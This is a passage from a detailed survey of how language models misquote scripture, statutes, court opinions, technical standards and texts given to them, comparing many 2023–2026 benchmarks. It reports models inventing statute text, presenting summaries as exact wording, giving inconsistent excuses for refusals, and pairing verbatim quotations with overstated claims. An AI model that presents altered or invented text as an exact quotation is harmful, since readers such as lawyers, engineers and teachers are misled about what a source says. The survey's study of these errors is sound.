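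$\text{PPL}=P(t_1,\dots,t_n)^{-1/n}$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. Rearranging the formula gives $P=\text{PPL}^{-n}$, the chance of an exact recitation if the system samples tokens according to their probabilities. For a 30-token verse, that chance is 74% at a perplexity of 1.01 but only 6% at 1.1. So a small drop in familiarity can turn a verse the model usually gets right into one it almost always gets wrong.

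Kaiser's results are weak evidence of which translation the models quote best, because they include no passage in both translations. The models passed 25 of 33 attempts at the KJV and 13 of 22 at the NIV, but without Obadiah the NIV would lead, with 10 of 11. A fair comparison would use the same verses in each translation.

### The YouVersion figures

The most widely repeated numbers on Bible misquotation come from Gruenewald, the head of YouVersion. In an interview with Christian Daily International, which Australian Prayer Network reposted on 22 March 2026, Gruenewald put the error rate between 15% and 60%. According to the fuller text in Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*, 15% is the minimum for the best model when quoting "the most popular versions of the Bible that are most indexed", and 60% is for some of the other models.

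Gruenewald did not name the models or give the number of verses, the prompt or the scoring rule, and YouVersion does not appear to have published the test. According to the same article, some of the errors may involve commas or minor changes of wording, so punctuation apparently counted. The figures are therefore hard to use, because a model that replaced a comma with a semicolon in 15% of verses but got every word right would have the same error rate as one that changed a word in 15% of verses.

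YouVersion's 15% figure could be right even though Sanger found very few errors and three of Kaiser's models made none. YouVersion may have counted the kind of punctuation faults that Sanger treated as minor. Kaiser's test was also short. A model that misquoted 15% of all passages would still have a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of getting five randomly chosen ones right.

The remark about the most indexed versions also suggests that models do worse on less common translations. This is plausible, but Gruenewald gave no separate figures for those translations.

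### Newer models and other scriptures

ChatGPT receives about 70 million questions about religion each week, according to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, 45% of them were about Islam and 34% about Christianity. Yet no one seems to have published a count, with a stated method, of how often the leading models of late 2026 misquote scripture.

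Related tests do suggest large improvements. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tested models between December 2025 and March 2026 with multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, hadith and Islamic law. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 26.6% on identifying verses, GPT-4 35.5%, GPT-4o 72.5% and GPT-5 98.9%. GPT-5's score shows that it has learned a great deal about the text, but picking a verse from a list is easier than writing it out because the list supplies the words. A model could choose correctly every time and still change a word when quoting the verse from memory.

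Other 2026 evaluations cover different faults. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that answers commonly mentioned a hadith without its book, chapter or number, or relied on phrases such as "The Prophet said". Fabrication was much rarer. The missing references matter for drift because they leave readers with nothing to check the wording against. The cross-faith benchmark described in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* concerns how models represent religious traditions, so it does not measure drift either.

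*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which covers Islamic law, is the closest thing to a recent test of exact knowledge. It tested nine models, without retrieval, on 718 items drawn from 38 legal texts written over 1,200 years. Human experts and a language model assessed the answers. The best model was correct 67.65% of the time and hallucinated (gave false or invented information) 21.25% of the time.

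Hallucination rates reached 73% on some tasks of moderate difficulty that call for exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a contract or bringing together the articles of a legal code. Models did better on tasks that human experts consider harder, such as applying a rule to a new case by analogy. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that a model can get through the harder tasks with general understanding and long explanations, while a list of conditions is either right or wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly helped, and only two of the nine models improved by more than 1%.

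If that explanation is right, a model's skill at discussing a text is a poor guide to whether it can quote the text. But the evidence is indirect. A model could list every condition of a contract in its own words and get the law right without quoting the contract accurately. The judges may also have found it easier to spot a wrong item in a list than a weak step in a long argument.

The available tests for other traditions do not measure recitation. *PaliBench* (2026) scores ten models on translating 1,700 passages from the Pali Buddhist canon, each with English versions by three established scholars. The best models' translations had a semantic similarity above 0.94 to the human ones, and over 93% of their passages fell within the normal range of difference between translators. That is excellent for translation, but such a passage could still differ from a particular translator's text as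 much as another scholar's version does. If a model presented it as that translator's work, this would be a clear case of silent drift.

*Fùxì* (2025), a benchmark for classical Chinese, comes closer to testing recitation. In one task, models name the source of famous quotations. In another, they receive a modern Chinese version of a classical poem and must produce the original. A model that hasn't memorized the poem has to compose something with the same meaning. Exact-match scoring would distinguish these compositions from correct recitations, and a fluent but wrong poem would look much like a misquoted verse of scripture.

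No published recitation test appears to cover Hindu scriptures or Jewish texts in Hebrew and Aramaic. Three of Kaiser's passages (from Obadiah, Lamentations and 2 Chronicles) belong to the Hebrew Bible, but Kaiser asked for them in English translations made by Christians.

### Percentages of different things

The best commercial model in the Malaysian test generated 69% of Qur'an verses exactly, and Kaiser's eleven models together passed 38 of 55 attempts, which is coincidentally also 69%. Kaiser's figure averages strong and weak models over five English passages, one of them extremely famous.

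The results for YouVersion's best model and ALLaM don't show which model quotes scripture better, or whether the Bible is easier to quote than the Qur'an. If YouVersion's best model misquotes at least 15% of the time, it is right at most 85% of the time, which is close to ALLaM's 84.06%. But differences in commas may have counted as errors for YouVersion's model, and differences in vowel signs did count as errors for ALLaM. ALLaM also chose its own verses.

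Both Kaiser and Mubarak et al. tested Llama 3.1 8B. It passed on one of Kaiser's five Bible passages (20%) and on 4.77% of its Qur'an quotations in Mubarak et al.'s test. The 20% rests on John 3:16 alone, and a different choice of five passages could easily have produced 0%, so these figures don't show that the model recalls the Bible four times as well as the Qur'an.

The tests also differ in how they score omitted quotations. The IslamicEval rates are calculated only from the quotations a model gave, so leaving one out carries no penalty. A model that quoted one verse correctly and nothing else would score 100%. Jais's answers averaged only 46 words and fewer than one Qur'an quotation each. Kaiser's test required an answer to every prompt, and a model that refused would have failed.

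Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, had three systems write essays on 50 Islamic topics. A language model with search tools then rated each essay from 1 to 5 for its citations and use of sources, taking off points for references it could not fully confirm. GPT-4o averaged 3.38, Ansari AI (a chatbot that retrieves Qur'an and hadith texts) 3.32, and Fanar 1.82. These scores can't be converted into exact-match rates, since an essay with one altered verse might lose the same number of points as an essay with one untraceable reference.

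The overall accuracy rate in the IslamicEval results depends on how it is calculated. Pooling all the Qur'an quotations gives about 60% correct, but averaging the six models' rates gives 47%. The version of Gemma with retrieval produced more than a third of the quotations, and its high accuracy raises the pooled rate.

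## Laws, court opinions and standards quoted from memory

Statutes suit a recitation test because each provision has a number, an official text and a date. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, asked 32 models for the exact wording of 200 provisions of German law. Half were those that appear in the most German court decisions, mostly rules of court procedure and sections of the Civil Code. The other half were those cited most often in the reference solutions to 81 practice exams in public law. The models had no search tools, and the score was ROUGE-L F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

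The table below shows results for ten of the 32 models. The last column gives a separate score for the full legal opinions they wrote on the exam cases, which three language models graded against the reference solutions.

| Model | Provisions courts cite most | Provisions from exam cases | Legal opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.97 | 74.54 | 76.42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.83 | 74.92 | 67.10 |
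| Mistral Large | 50.54 | 56.46 | 37.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.06 | 50.82 | 43.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.13 | 23.11 | 24.44 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28.84 | 36.09 | 37.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.41 | 21.74 | 34.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.12 | 14.52 | 16.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.20 | 7.42 | 4.81 |
| Phi-4 mini | 8.46 | 7.68 | 5.43 |

The table includes the highest and lowest score on each set, but most models scored near the low end. Only three models scored above 50 on the provisions courts cite most, and the median was about 17. On the exam provisions, four scored above 50 and the median was about 21. Even these low scores may overstate what the models remember, because any two German provisions share some words, such as articles and conjunctions, in the same order. A score of 8 may therefore reflect no knowledge of the text.

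The top score is also hard to interpret because it is an average. Claude Opus 5 could have reached 90 by reciting 90 out of every 100 provisions perfectly and failing completely on the other ten, or by getting about one word in ten wrong in every provision. A lawyer could use the model with some care in the first case, but could not safely quote anything from it in the second.

### A prompt that allowed summaries

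The system message in this test, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, called for the current text of the law or, if the model could not supply it, the most detailed summary it could give. A model that summarised a provision it could not reproduce was therefore following instructions, so a low score does not by itself show silent drift.

The same system message told the models to leave out warnings and introductions, which discouraged them from labelling a summary as a summary. The user's message then asked for "the exact wording". Someone who saw only that question and the answer could easily mistake a summary for the text of the law. In a commercial chatbot, where users do not normally see the system message, these instructions would produce silent drift even from a model that followed them.

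Sorting the models' answers into summaries and failed quotations would show how much drift there was. Outsiders cannot do this because Zubaer and colleagues released the scores but not the answers.

Two other details of the test affect the scores. The official text came mainly from a copy of German federal law dated 9 February 2026, so a model that had learned an older version of an amended provision would lose points for quoting that version correctly. Amendments can hardly explain an 80-point gap, though. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5 ran inside an agent program with its own system prompt. Transcripts show that it opened only the file containing the prompt, so it seems to have answered from memory.

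### Which laws the models know

Frequent citation did not make a provision easier to recite. Of the 32 models, 21 scored higher on the exam provisions than on those courts cite most. A court can cite a law without quoting it, for example when it orders the loser to pay costs under section 154 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. A model probably needs repeated exposure to the wording, which citation counts measure poorly.

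Size did not reliably predict scores either. Mistral Large, with 675 billion parameters, was the best open model on both sets, but a slightly larger model, an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, scored only about 25. Training on German may have helped a little. Soofi-S-Isar, from a German consortium that gave German text extra weight in training, scored 24.92 and 26.16, the best results among open models of 20 to 40 billion parameters. A model adapted to German tax law did worse, at 17.16 and 14.01.

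Models that recited well usually wrote better legal opinions. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92 for the exam provisions and 0.81 for the others, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This doesn't rule out the suggestion by Elmahjub and colleagues that models can discuss Islamic law well without knowing it exactly, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Some individual models also departed widely from this pattern. Mistral Large and Mistral Medium wrote opinions of nearly equal quality, although Large recited the provisions far better. GPT-5 mini wrote much better opinions than Llama 4 Maverick, but scored less than half as much at reciting the provisions courts cite most.

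### Chinese statutes

Xu and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on Chinese national statutes, sometimes down to a single numbered item within a paragraph. They did not give the models the option to summarize, so a reworded provision in their results is a much clearer case of drift.

ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored highest on every measure, with a ROUGE-L of 0.555 on a scale of 0 to 1. Its score for shared runs of words (BLEU) was 0.451, compared with 0.253 for the runner-up, DeepSeek-V3. The top four models were all Chinese. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o1 were the bottom three on almost every measure.

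Xu and colleagues also report that Doubao's answers needed an average of 47.8 single-character changes to match the law. They interpret this as about one wrong character in eleven, but that would require provisions averaging more than 500 characters, and every correct text printed in their appendix has fewer than 100. In provisions that short, 47.8 changes would mean that about half the text or more was wrong. This fits the ROUGE-L score much better, though a few very long provisions may have raised the average number of changes.

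In a second, reverse task, Xu and colleagues gave the models the text of a provision and asked for its number. Doubao named the right article 58.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 55.8%, but DeepSeek-R1 was almost five percentage points ahead at naming both the right article and the right paragraph. DeepSeek-R1 came only fourth in recitation, so a model can apparently identify where a sentence belongs without being able to reproduce it.

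Some of the low scores may come from refusals. On the numbering task, o1's output often stated it could not give the answer. Xu and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so o1's scores mix these refusals with wrong answers.

### Errors in statute recitation

Xu and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's mistakes into several classes and gave examples of each:

| Error | Provision requested | DeepSeek-R1's answer |
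|---|---|---|
| Small rewording | Patent Law, Art. 20(1) | "Specific measures" in place of "procedures, time limits, etc." |
| Text from another article | Advertising Law, Art. 45 | The correct text, then fines taken from Art. 64 |
| Invention | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Art. 48 | A rule for people stranded by disasters or equipment failure |
| Wrong numbering | Administrative Litigation Law, Art. 25(2) | Paragraphs 2 and 3 together |
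| Wrong version | Civil Procedure Law, Art. 43(3) | A rule on challenging decisions about a judge's withdrawal |
| Refusal | Company Law, Art. 233(1) | A claim that its knowledge ended in October 2023 |

The examples show what can go wrong, but without the frequency of each class of error, they don't show whether a checker will mostly encounter small rewordings or wrong articles.

The error in the Advertising Law answer is especially hard to spot. Article 45 requires those who run public places, telecommunications services and internet platforms to stop illegal advertising that they know about or should know about, and it ends there. DeepSeek-R1 replaced the final full stop with a semicolon and added the fines for failing to act. Chinese law does impose those fines for breaching this duty, so even a lawyer might not suspect that they are not in Article 45.

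Anyone who knows the subject can catch the invented article more easily. The real Article 48 lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China and cross the border with their passport and residence card. DeepSeek-R1's version is about reporting to the police after being stranded, not about permanent residents.

The wrong-version error could mislead even a reader who checks the quotation. The real paragraph makes judicial personnel liable for bribery and for deliberately bending the law, but DeepSeek-R1 returned a rule that lets a party ask once for a review of a decision about whether someone must withdraw from the case. Xu and colleagues trace this rule to an older version of the law. If they are right, a search for the quoted sentence would find a genuine source.

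DeepSeek-R1's explanations for its refusals were unreliable. The Company Law answer gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, but its refusal to quote the tariff statute gave July 2024. Its explanation for a law on food security was that public databases did not yet have the full text. For a law on animal diseases, it cited unnamed "relevant regulations".

### Passing the exam without knowing the text

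*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately language models recite 3,165 provisions of Chinese labour law and related rules. The instructions required the complete text and prohibited paraphrase and explanation. On ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1, Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo scored 0.66, a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 0.42, and GPT-4o scored 0.17.

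GPT-4o correctly answered 80% of the single-choice exam questions in the same benchmark. It evidently knew a good deal of labour law but could reproduce very little of the law's wording. Refusals may have lowered its recitation score, since the benchmark counted unusable answers as zero.

Lan and colleagues also trained their own model, LaborLawLLM, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 51,236 examples that included requests to recite statutes. It answered all the single-choice questions correctly but scored only 0.56 on recitation. That score is more disappointing if the training examples contained the provisions in the test, because the model then got much of the wording wrong even after eight passes through them. If provisions were missing from the training examples, there was no particular reason to expect it to reproduce them from memory.

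The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 24.06 and 25.00 out of 100 on the German test, compared with the equivalent of 42 on Chinese labour law. Chinese statutes may well have appeared more often in the training data of a Chinese company's model, but the size of the gap means little because the German prompt allowed summaries and ROUGE-L scores for Chinese can differ depending on whether the metric counts characters or words.

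### Judges' words

Court opinions are harder to quote from memory than statutes because they have no short numbered articles and most are little read. In an early experiment, Curran, Bethell and Lansley of the law firm Travers Smith tested OpenAI models on judgments that quote earlier judgments or legislation (*Hallucination is the last thing you need*, 2023). Each prompt contained a passage from a real judgment up to the start of a quotation, and the model had to supply the quoted words.

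The first model tested, text-davinci-003, failed to reproduce a famous remark by the English judge Lord Denning. In *Spurling v Bradshaw* (1956), Denning said that some contract clauses would need "a red hand" pointing to them before a customer had fair notice. The model instead invented three sentences that made a similar point about notice, one beginning "No man is bound to abide by any term or condition". Anyone who looked up the citation would have found that the case, judge and subject were right, but the quoted words were not in the judgment.

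GPT-4 did much better on the same remark, using a later judgment that quotes it. It gave the red hand sentence correctly and put another sentence before it, about unreasonable clauses needing more notice. The added sentence is Denning's own preceding sentence, with "the more unreasonable a clause is" changed to "the more unreasonable the clause", though Curran and colleagues treat it as extra text.

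A later judgment quotes Denning's opinion with a typing error, "read hand" instead of "red hand". GPT-4 wrote "red", which matches Denning's opinion but counts as a mistake when checked against the later judgment. A checker therefore has to decide whether the reference text is the original or the document that quotes it.

The other results varied widely. GPT-4 completed a quotation in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, one of the best-known cases in British law, word for word. Curran and colleagues suggest that the case's fame may explain this, which would fit Kaiser's results for John 3:16 and Obadiah. In a libel case, GPT-4 replaced a judge's statement about who is liable for a publication with one about when publication takes place.

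GPT-4 almost perfectly reproduced most of a long section of an 1886 law on the custody of children, which is quoted in *Gillick v West Norfolk*. Near the end, the section allows a court to make orders about the mother's costs and "the liability of the father for the same". GPT-4 wrote only of "the costs of the application", which reads like ordinary legal English but omits the father's liability.

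The people who ran the test chose these few examples, and the models they tested are now more than three years old, so the examples cannot give an error rate. The design is still useful because it resembles how a lawyer drafts. The model receives an argument that needs support and has to produce the quotation that comes next.

### False quotations in court filings

Some false quotations have reached courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions in which someone relied on material made up by AI. The database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

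Those totals cover every kind of fault. Pfefferkorn explains that Charlotin distinguishes invented cases from false quotations of real ones, misrepresentations of real cases, and reliance on cases that are no longer good law. Invented citations are the most frequent in a Social Science Space ranking that runs to mid-December 2025, which also lists false quotations among the common types.

The entries in Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, also give a number for each fault. Four of them show how differently the faults can combine:

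| Case | Date | Invented cases | False quotations | Misrepresented authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | June 2023 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Martin v. Hawaii* | September 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell*, Colorado | July 2025 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett*, Vermont | November 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Charlotin records only one fault in *LaRoche v. Sterett*, a false quotation from case law in a lawyer's filing. The entry lists no invented case, so the lawyer evidently attributed the false words to a real decision. The court ordered the lawyer to file a copy of its order in every pending Vermont Superior Court case where the lawyer appeared, which disclosed the false quotation to judges and opponents who had never seen it.

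The number of false quotations in Charlotin's database, which anyone can download, would be a poor measure of drift because the same label covers both a real sentence with one altered word and a sentence that no judge ever wrote. Separating the two would require comparing each quotation with the opinion it is attributed to, as the specialists did for the Qur'an and hadith in IslamicEval.

The filings also do not show whether a model was quoting from memory. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, Charlotin names seven AI tools, including the AI in Westlaw, a legal research service. For *Martin v. Hawaii*, brought by someone without a lawyer, Charlotin lists the tool as unidentified. When the tool is unknown, a false quotation could come from a model reciting from memory, a retrieval system finding the wrong passage, or a person's mistake.

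The count is probably too low for false quotations. Searching for a case by name can expose an invented case, but a misquotation from a real case is found only if someone compares it with the opinion. Courts are beginning to require more checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new rule requiring verification that legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read this as a duty to check only names and page numbers, and leave a misquotation in place.

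The database also does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many quotations lawyers take from language models or how many of those are exact. Its figures show that false quotations reach courts and that judges penalise them.

Curran and colleagues were more worried about errors that nobody notices. A slightly altered quotation could pass from a brief into a judgment, which later courts could quote. After enough repetitions, the altered wording might replace the original in practice. Curran and colleagues raised this as a possibility and had no example of it.

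### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In technical standards, changing one verb can turn a requirement into a recommendation. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so if a model misquotes "the valve shall close" as "the valve should close", a manufacturer could leave out the feature and believe the product still complies.

Many internet standards state that words such as "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY" have their special meanings only in capitals. A comparison that ignores capitalization would miss a change from "SHOULD" to "should".

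Statutes also depend on modal verbs. In German administrative law, *muss* ("must") binds an authority, *soll* ("should") binds it except in unusual cases, and *kann* ("may") usually lets it choose. The published scores for the German provisions cannot show how often models confuse these words, because ROUGE-L counts every swapped word the same.

The Chinese examples include one change of this kind. When DeepSeek-R1 added the fines to Article 45 of the Advertising Law, it wrote that the regulator "may" confiscate illegal income. The penalty belongs in Article 64, which has no "may" at that point and requires the regulator to confiscate the income. The model therefore also made part of the penalty optional.

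GPT-4 made a similar change in Curran and colleagues' test. Under a British statute, regulations "may provide" for one person to carry out certain acts of an employment tribunal. GPT-4 instead wrote that a tribunal "shall be constituted" by a chairman sitting alone in some circumstances, if the parties agree. Almost nothing of the original remains, so this is closer to invention than to drift, but a reader would still mistake a permission for a command.

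Two examples cannot show whether models tend to weaken obligations or strengthen them. Measuring this would be fairly simple once a program has aligned each quotation with its source. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of places where the source has the modal verb $a$ and the quotation has $b$, with "missing" as one possible value of $b$. The share of modal verbs that survive is then

$\text{modal accuracy}=\frac{\sum_a n_{aa}}{\sum_a\sum_b n_{ab}}$

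The individual counts would be more useful than the overall share. Many changes from "shall" to "should" would mean the model makes standards look more lenient than they are, while many changes from "should" to "shall" would mean it invents requirements. Verbs the model adds, like DeepSeek-R1's "may", need a separate count because they have no counterpart in the source.

### Standards behind a paywall

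Internet standards would be a good place to start testing, because they are free to read and their publisher does not change a numbered document after publishing it. Many other standards are harder to test. ISO sells its standards, and publishers of building codes often let people read the text online but restrict copying.

A model may score low on a paywalled standard because the text was missing from its training data. It may have learned about the standard only from summaries, training courses and consultants' websites. It could then reproduce a consultant's paraphrase perfectly and present it as the standard. The wording would be wrong even though the model had recalled its source accurately. A model might also refuse to quote a standard because the text is under copyright. A test that reports only an average score would mix these cases with ordinary drift.

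ISO lets anyone read the opening sections of many standards, including the scope and definitions, but charges for the later sections, which contain the requirements and most of the "shall" clauses. Testing a model only on the free sections would not be enough, because it could quote those accurately and still misquote the requirements that engineers have to follow.

Copyright also makes results harder to verify. A tester can buy a standard and compare a model's answers with it, but may not be able to publish the correct text beside them. Zubaer and colleagues had this problem with their exam cases, which they could not release, and acknowledge that nobody else can fully reproduce their essay results. Their recitation test avoids the problem because anyone may copy German statutes.

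Ordinary users face the same barrier. They can usually check a chatbot's version of a statute in a minute, but to check its version of an ISO clause they may have to buy the standard first. People without a copy are probably also the most likely to ask a chatbot what the standard says.

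## Copying a text the model has been given

An engineer who has bought an ISO standard can paste a clause into a chatbot, which then only has to copy it. In favourable tests, the best models make almost no errors. Smaller models get many quotations wrong, and models do much worse when they have to return a long passage, edit a document or pass a text on many times.

In IslamicEval, more than a third of Gemma's hadith quotations were wrong even with retrieval, but the results don't show whether the search found the wrong passage or the model miscopied the right one. Later tests separate these two errors better.

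### Quotations from medical guidelines

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well fourteen models quote clinical guidelines. They took four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association and had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions that the guidelines answer. For each question, every model received the same relevant sections, chosen by a search step. The instructions required each model to follow every clinical claim with a section name and a short verbatim quotation from that section.

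A program then looked for each quotation in the section the model had named. It counted a quotation as exact only if every character matched. It also passed quotations that matched after normalisation, which ignored capitals, spacing, styles of dash and quotation mark, and the guideline's own reference numbers. Quotations with an ellipsis passed if the pieces on either side appeared in the section in the right order.

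| Model | Quotations | Exact | Passed in any form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 673 | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 676 | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% |

The six models not shown here all passed at least 97% of the time, so only three of the fourteen did badly. GPT-5 mini did much better when it was given the text. It scored about 17 and 22 out of 100 when reciting German law from memory, but copied 96.7% of its guideline quotations exactly. The two tests use different scores and different texts, but those differences can hardly explain so large a gap.

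Nearly a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, about 187, passed only because the program normalised the text, ignoring capitals, spacing and similar details. Ignoring these details is reasonable for a medical guideline, but the same rule would accept "Lord" for "LORD" in the King James Version.

About 240 of Haiku's quotations failed altogether. Some of these failures may not involve changed wording, because a perfectly copied sentence also fails if the model names the wrong section. The program can pass a misleading quotation because it lets quotations start and stop anywhere. One of Claude Opus 5's quotations begins "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin", which leaves out who should be counselled. A quotation that began just after the word "unless" would also pass.

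The conditions favoured the models. They chose what to quote, and their quotations averaged only 108 to 208 characters, roughly a sentence. Most models also ran at a high reasoning setting, which gives them more time to work before they answer. Copying a whole two-page section, as a lawyer might need, is harder.

An exact quotation can also accompany an inaccurate paraphrase. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. When support was incomplete, the claim usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found most of the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had read. Some claims made a recommendation stronger than it was in the source, for example by changing "should" to "must". A language model acting as judge counted 40 of these among Claude Opus 5's 645 claims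 with a valid quotation, and a second judge counted 22. A reader who trusts a claim because its quotation is exact could therefore learn the wrong rule.

### Parents' words in interview transcripts

Large models differed far more in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, where the instructions were looser. An IEP (individualized education program) is the plan a school writes for a pupil with special needs. The models read ten interview transcripts and filled in a form with a "raw_quote" field for the parent's own words.

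DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 38 of its 40 quotations verbatim (95.0%), and Llama 4 Maverick copied 34 of 36 (94.4%). GPT-5.4 copied 15 of 32 (46.9%), and Gemini 3 Flash Preview copied 13 of 32 (40.6%). Ignoring punctuation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each matched the transcript in 19 of 32 quotations (59.4%). The other 13 from each model differed in more than punctuation.

The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not require the model to copy them exactly. A model could reasonably take this as permission to tidy up rambling speech, as a person taking minutes would. But a teacher who reads a field labelled "raw_quote" will assume the parent used those words. As with the German test that allowed summaries, the result is silent drift even if the model followed its instructions.

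GPT-5.4 had an exact rate of 94.3% in the clinical test, where the prompt did demand verbatim quotations. The tests also differ in language and type of text, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Unfamiliar material is an unlikely explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 had written the synthetic interviews.

Ten transcripts are too few for the small difference between DeepSeek and Llama to be meaningful. Each interview also produced several quotations, so the 32 from GPT-5.4 are not independent trials. The gap between the top two models and the bottom two is probably too large to be due to chance, but a stricter prompt could change it considerably.

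Training on examples also increased verbatim copying. Breeze-7B, a small model for Traditional Chinese, copied only 7 of 28 quotations verbatim before training. After fine-tuning on 582 completed forms, it copied 17 of 21 under the same settings. The special-education teachers who corrected the original forms had kept every quotation verbatim, so the model could learn the convention without an explicit rule. On 55 further transcripts, the trained model copied 87% to 89% of its quotations exactly.

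### Long clauses, JSON and repetition

In both of those tests, the model could choose a convenient sentence. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, instead asked for particular passages and scored an answer only if it matched the expected text completely. For contracts, the model had to find the requested clauses and return them in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The other tasks used scientific articles, computer code and random strings that resemble security keys. The percentages below are for small models without extra training:

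| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.67% | 68.28% | 54.15% | 53.60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.31% | 77.24% | 80.35% | 67.20% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.15% | 41.38% | 96.07% | 42.80% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, got 56.03% of the contract items right, while 93.0% of its quotations in the clinical test were exact. The contract score is lower partly because the contract test counts more kinds of failure. A model gets no credit for an item if it copies every word correctly but returns the wrong clause or includes an extra sentence.

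These other failures seem to account for most of the low contract scores, because the three small models reached between 90% and 99% on contracts after fine-tuning on examples of the task. They could apparently already copy the words, and mainly needed to learn which text to return and how to present it. On random strings, however, Qwen3-4B improved only from 53.60% to 56.00%.

Some errors were true miscopying. In one random string, a small model wrote a lower-case "p" for a capital "P" but got the surrounding characters right. In other cases, a model ran past the end of the passage or stopped too early. One model, asked for a full laboratory procedure from an article, stopped before the second sentence, which described the control cells. Because the quoted sentence was accurate, a reader would have no reason to suspect that the procedure continued. A model that stopped too early when quoting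 a statute could leave out an exception in the same way.

A much smaller test suggests that how a program formats the text it gives a model can also matter. In *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, Jo (2026) gave a one-billion-parameter model a stored answer and asked it to repeat the answer to the user. The model repeated the answer exactly in all nine attempts when it was a bare line after a marker, but in none of nine when it was inside quotation marks or a JSON field.

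Jo suggests that quotation marks and JSON invite the model to interpret or summarise the text. That may be right, but the test used one very small model, and nine attempts with the same content are weaker evidence than attempts with nine different texts would be. The exact format is undisclosed, so other researchers cannot repeat the test precisely. The test does show that anyone who tests copying should report how the source text appeared in the input. It also shows a risk that was easy to avoid, because the system already held the exact answer and could have displayed it without the model.

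Repeated text caused copying errors in the same system. The small model copied a 232-token answer perfectly but drifted into paraphrase and Chinese on a 236-token answer with repeated text. At one point it changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of computer memory.

Much larger models also struggle with repetition, at least in artificial texts. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and others to copy long strings made of two symbols, or to turn lists of numbers into computer code. All the models failed on a substantial share of inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%.

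To test whether repetition was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of four to ten symbols to make a string of 1,000 symbols, then changed some of the symbols at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. They suggest that a model finds its place by looking for an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written. If the same stretch occurs in several places, the model can continue from the wrong one.

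Scripture and law contain a lot of repetition. All 26 verses of Psalm 136 end with the same refrain, and statutes repeat phrases such as "subject to subsection (2)". A model that lost its place could skip a verse or copy one twice. But the words between the repetitions differ, which makes it much easier for a model to keep its place than in a string of ones and zeros. Wen and colleagues did not test prose, so their failure rates should not be applied to psalms or statutes.

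### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Models also reproduce text in tasks other than quoting. Someone who asks a chatbot to reorganise a contract expects the clauses to keep their wording, and may later quote from the new version. If the model changed a clause, the person will misquote the contract even if they copy that clause exactly.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage with DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks from 52 fields of work. Each task has an inverse. For example, the model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original accounts, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit.

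They ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 steps. After each round trip, a program broke the document into its parts and compared them with the parts of the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g did not.

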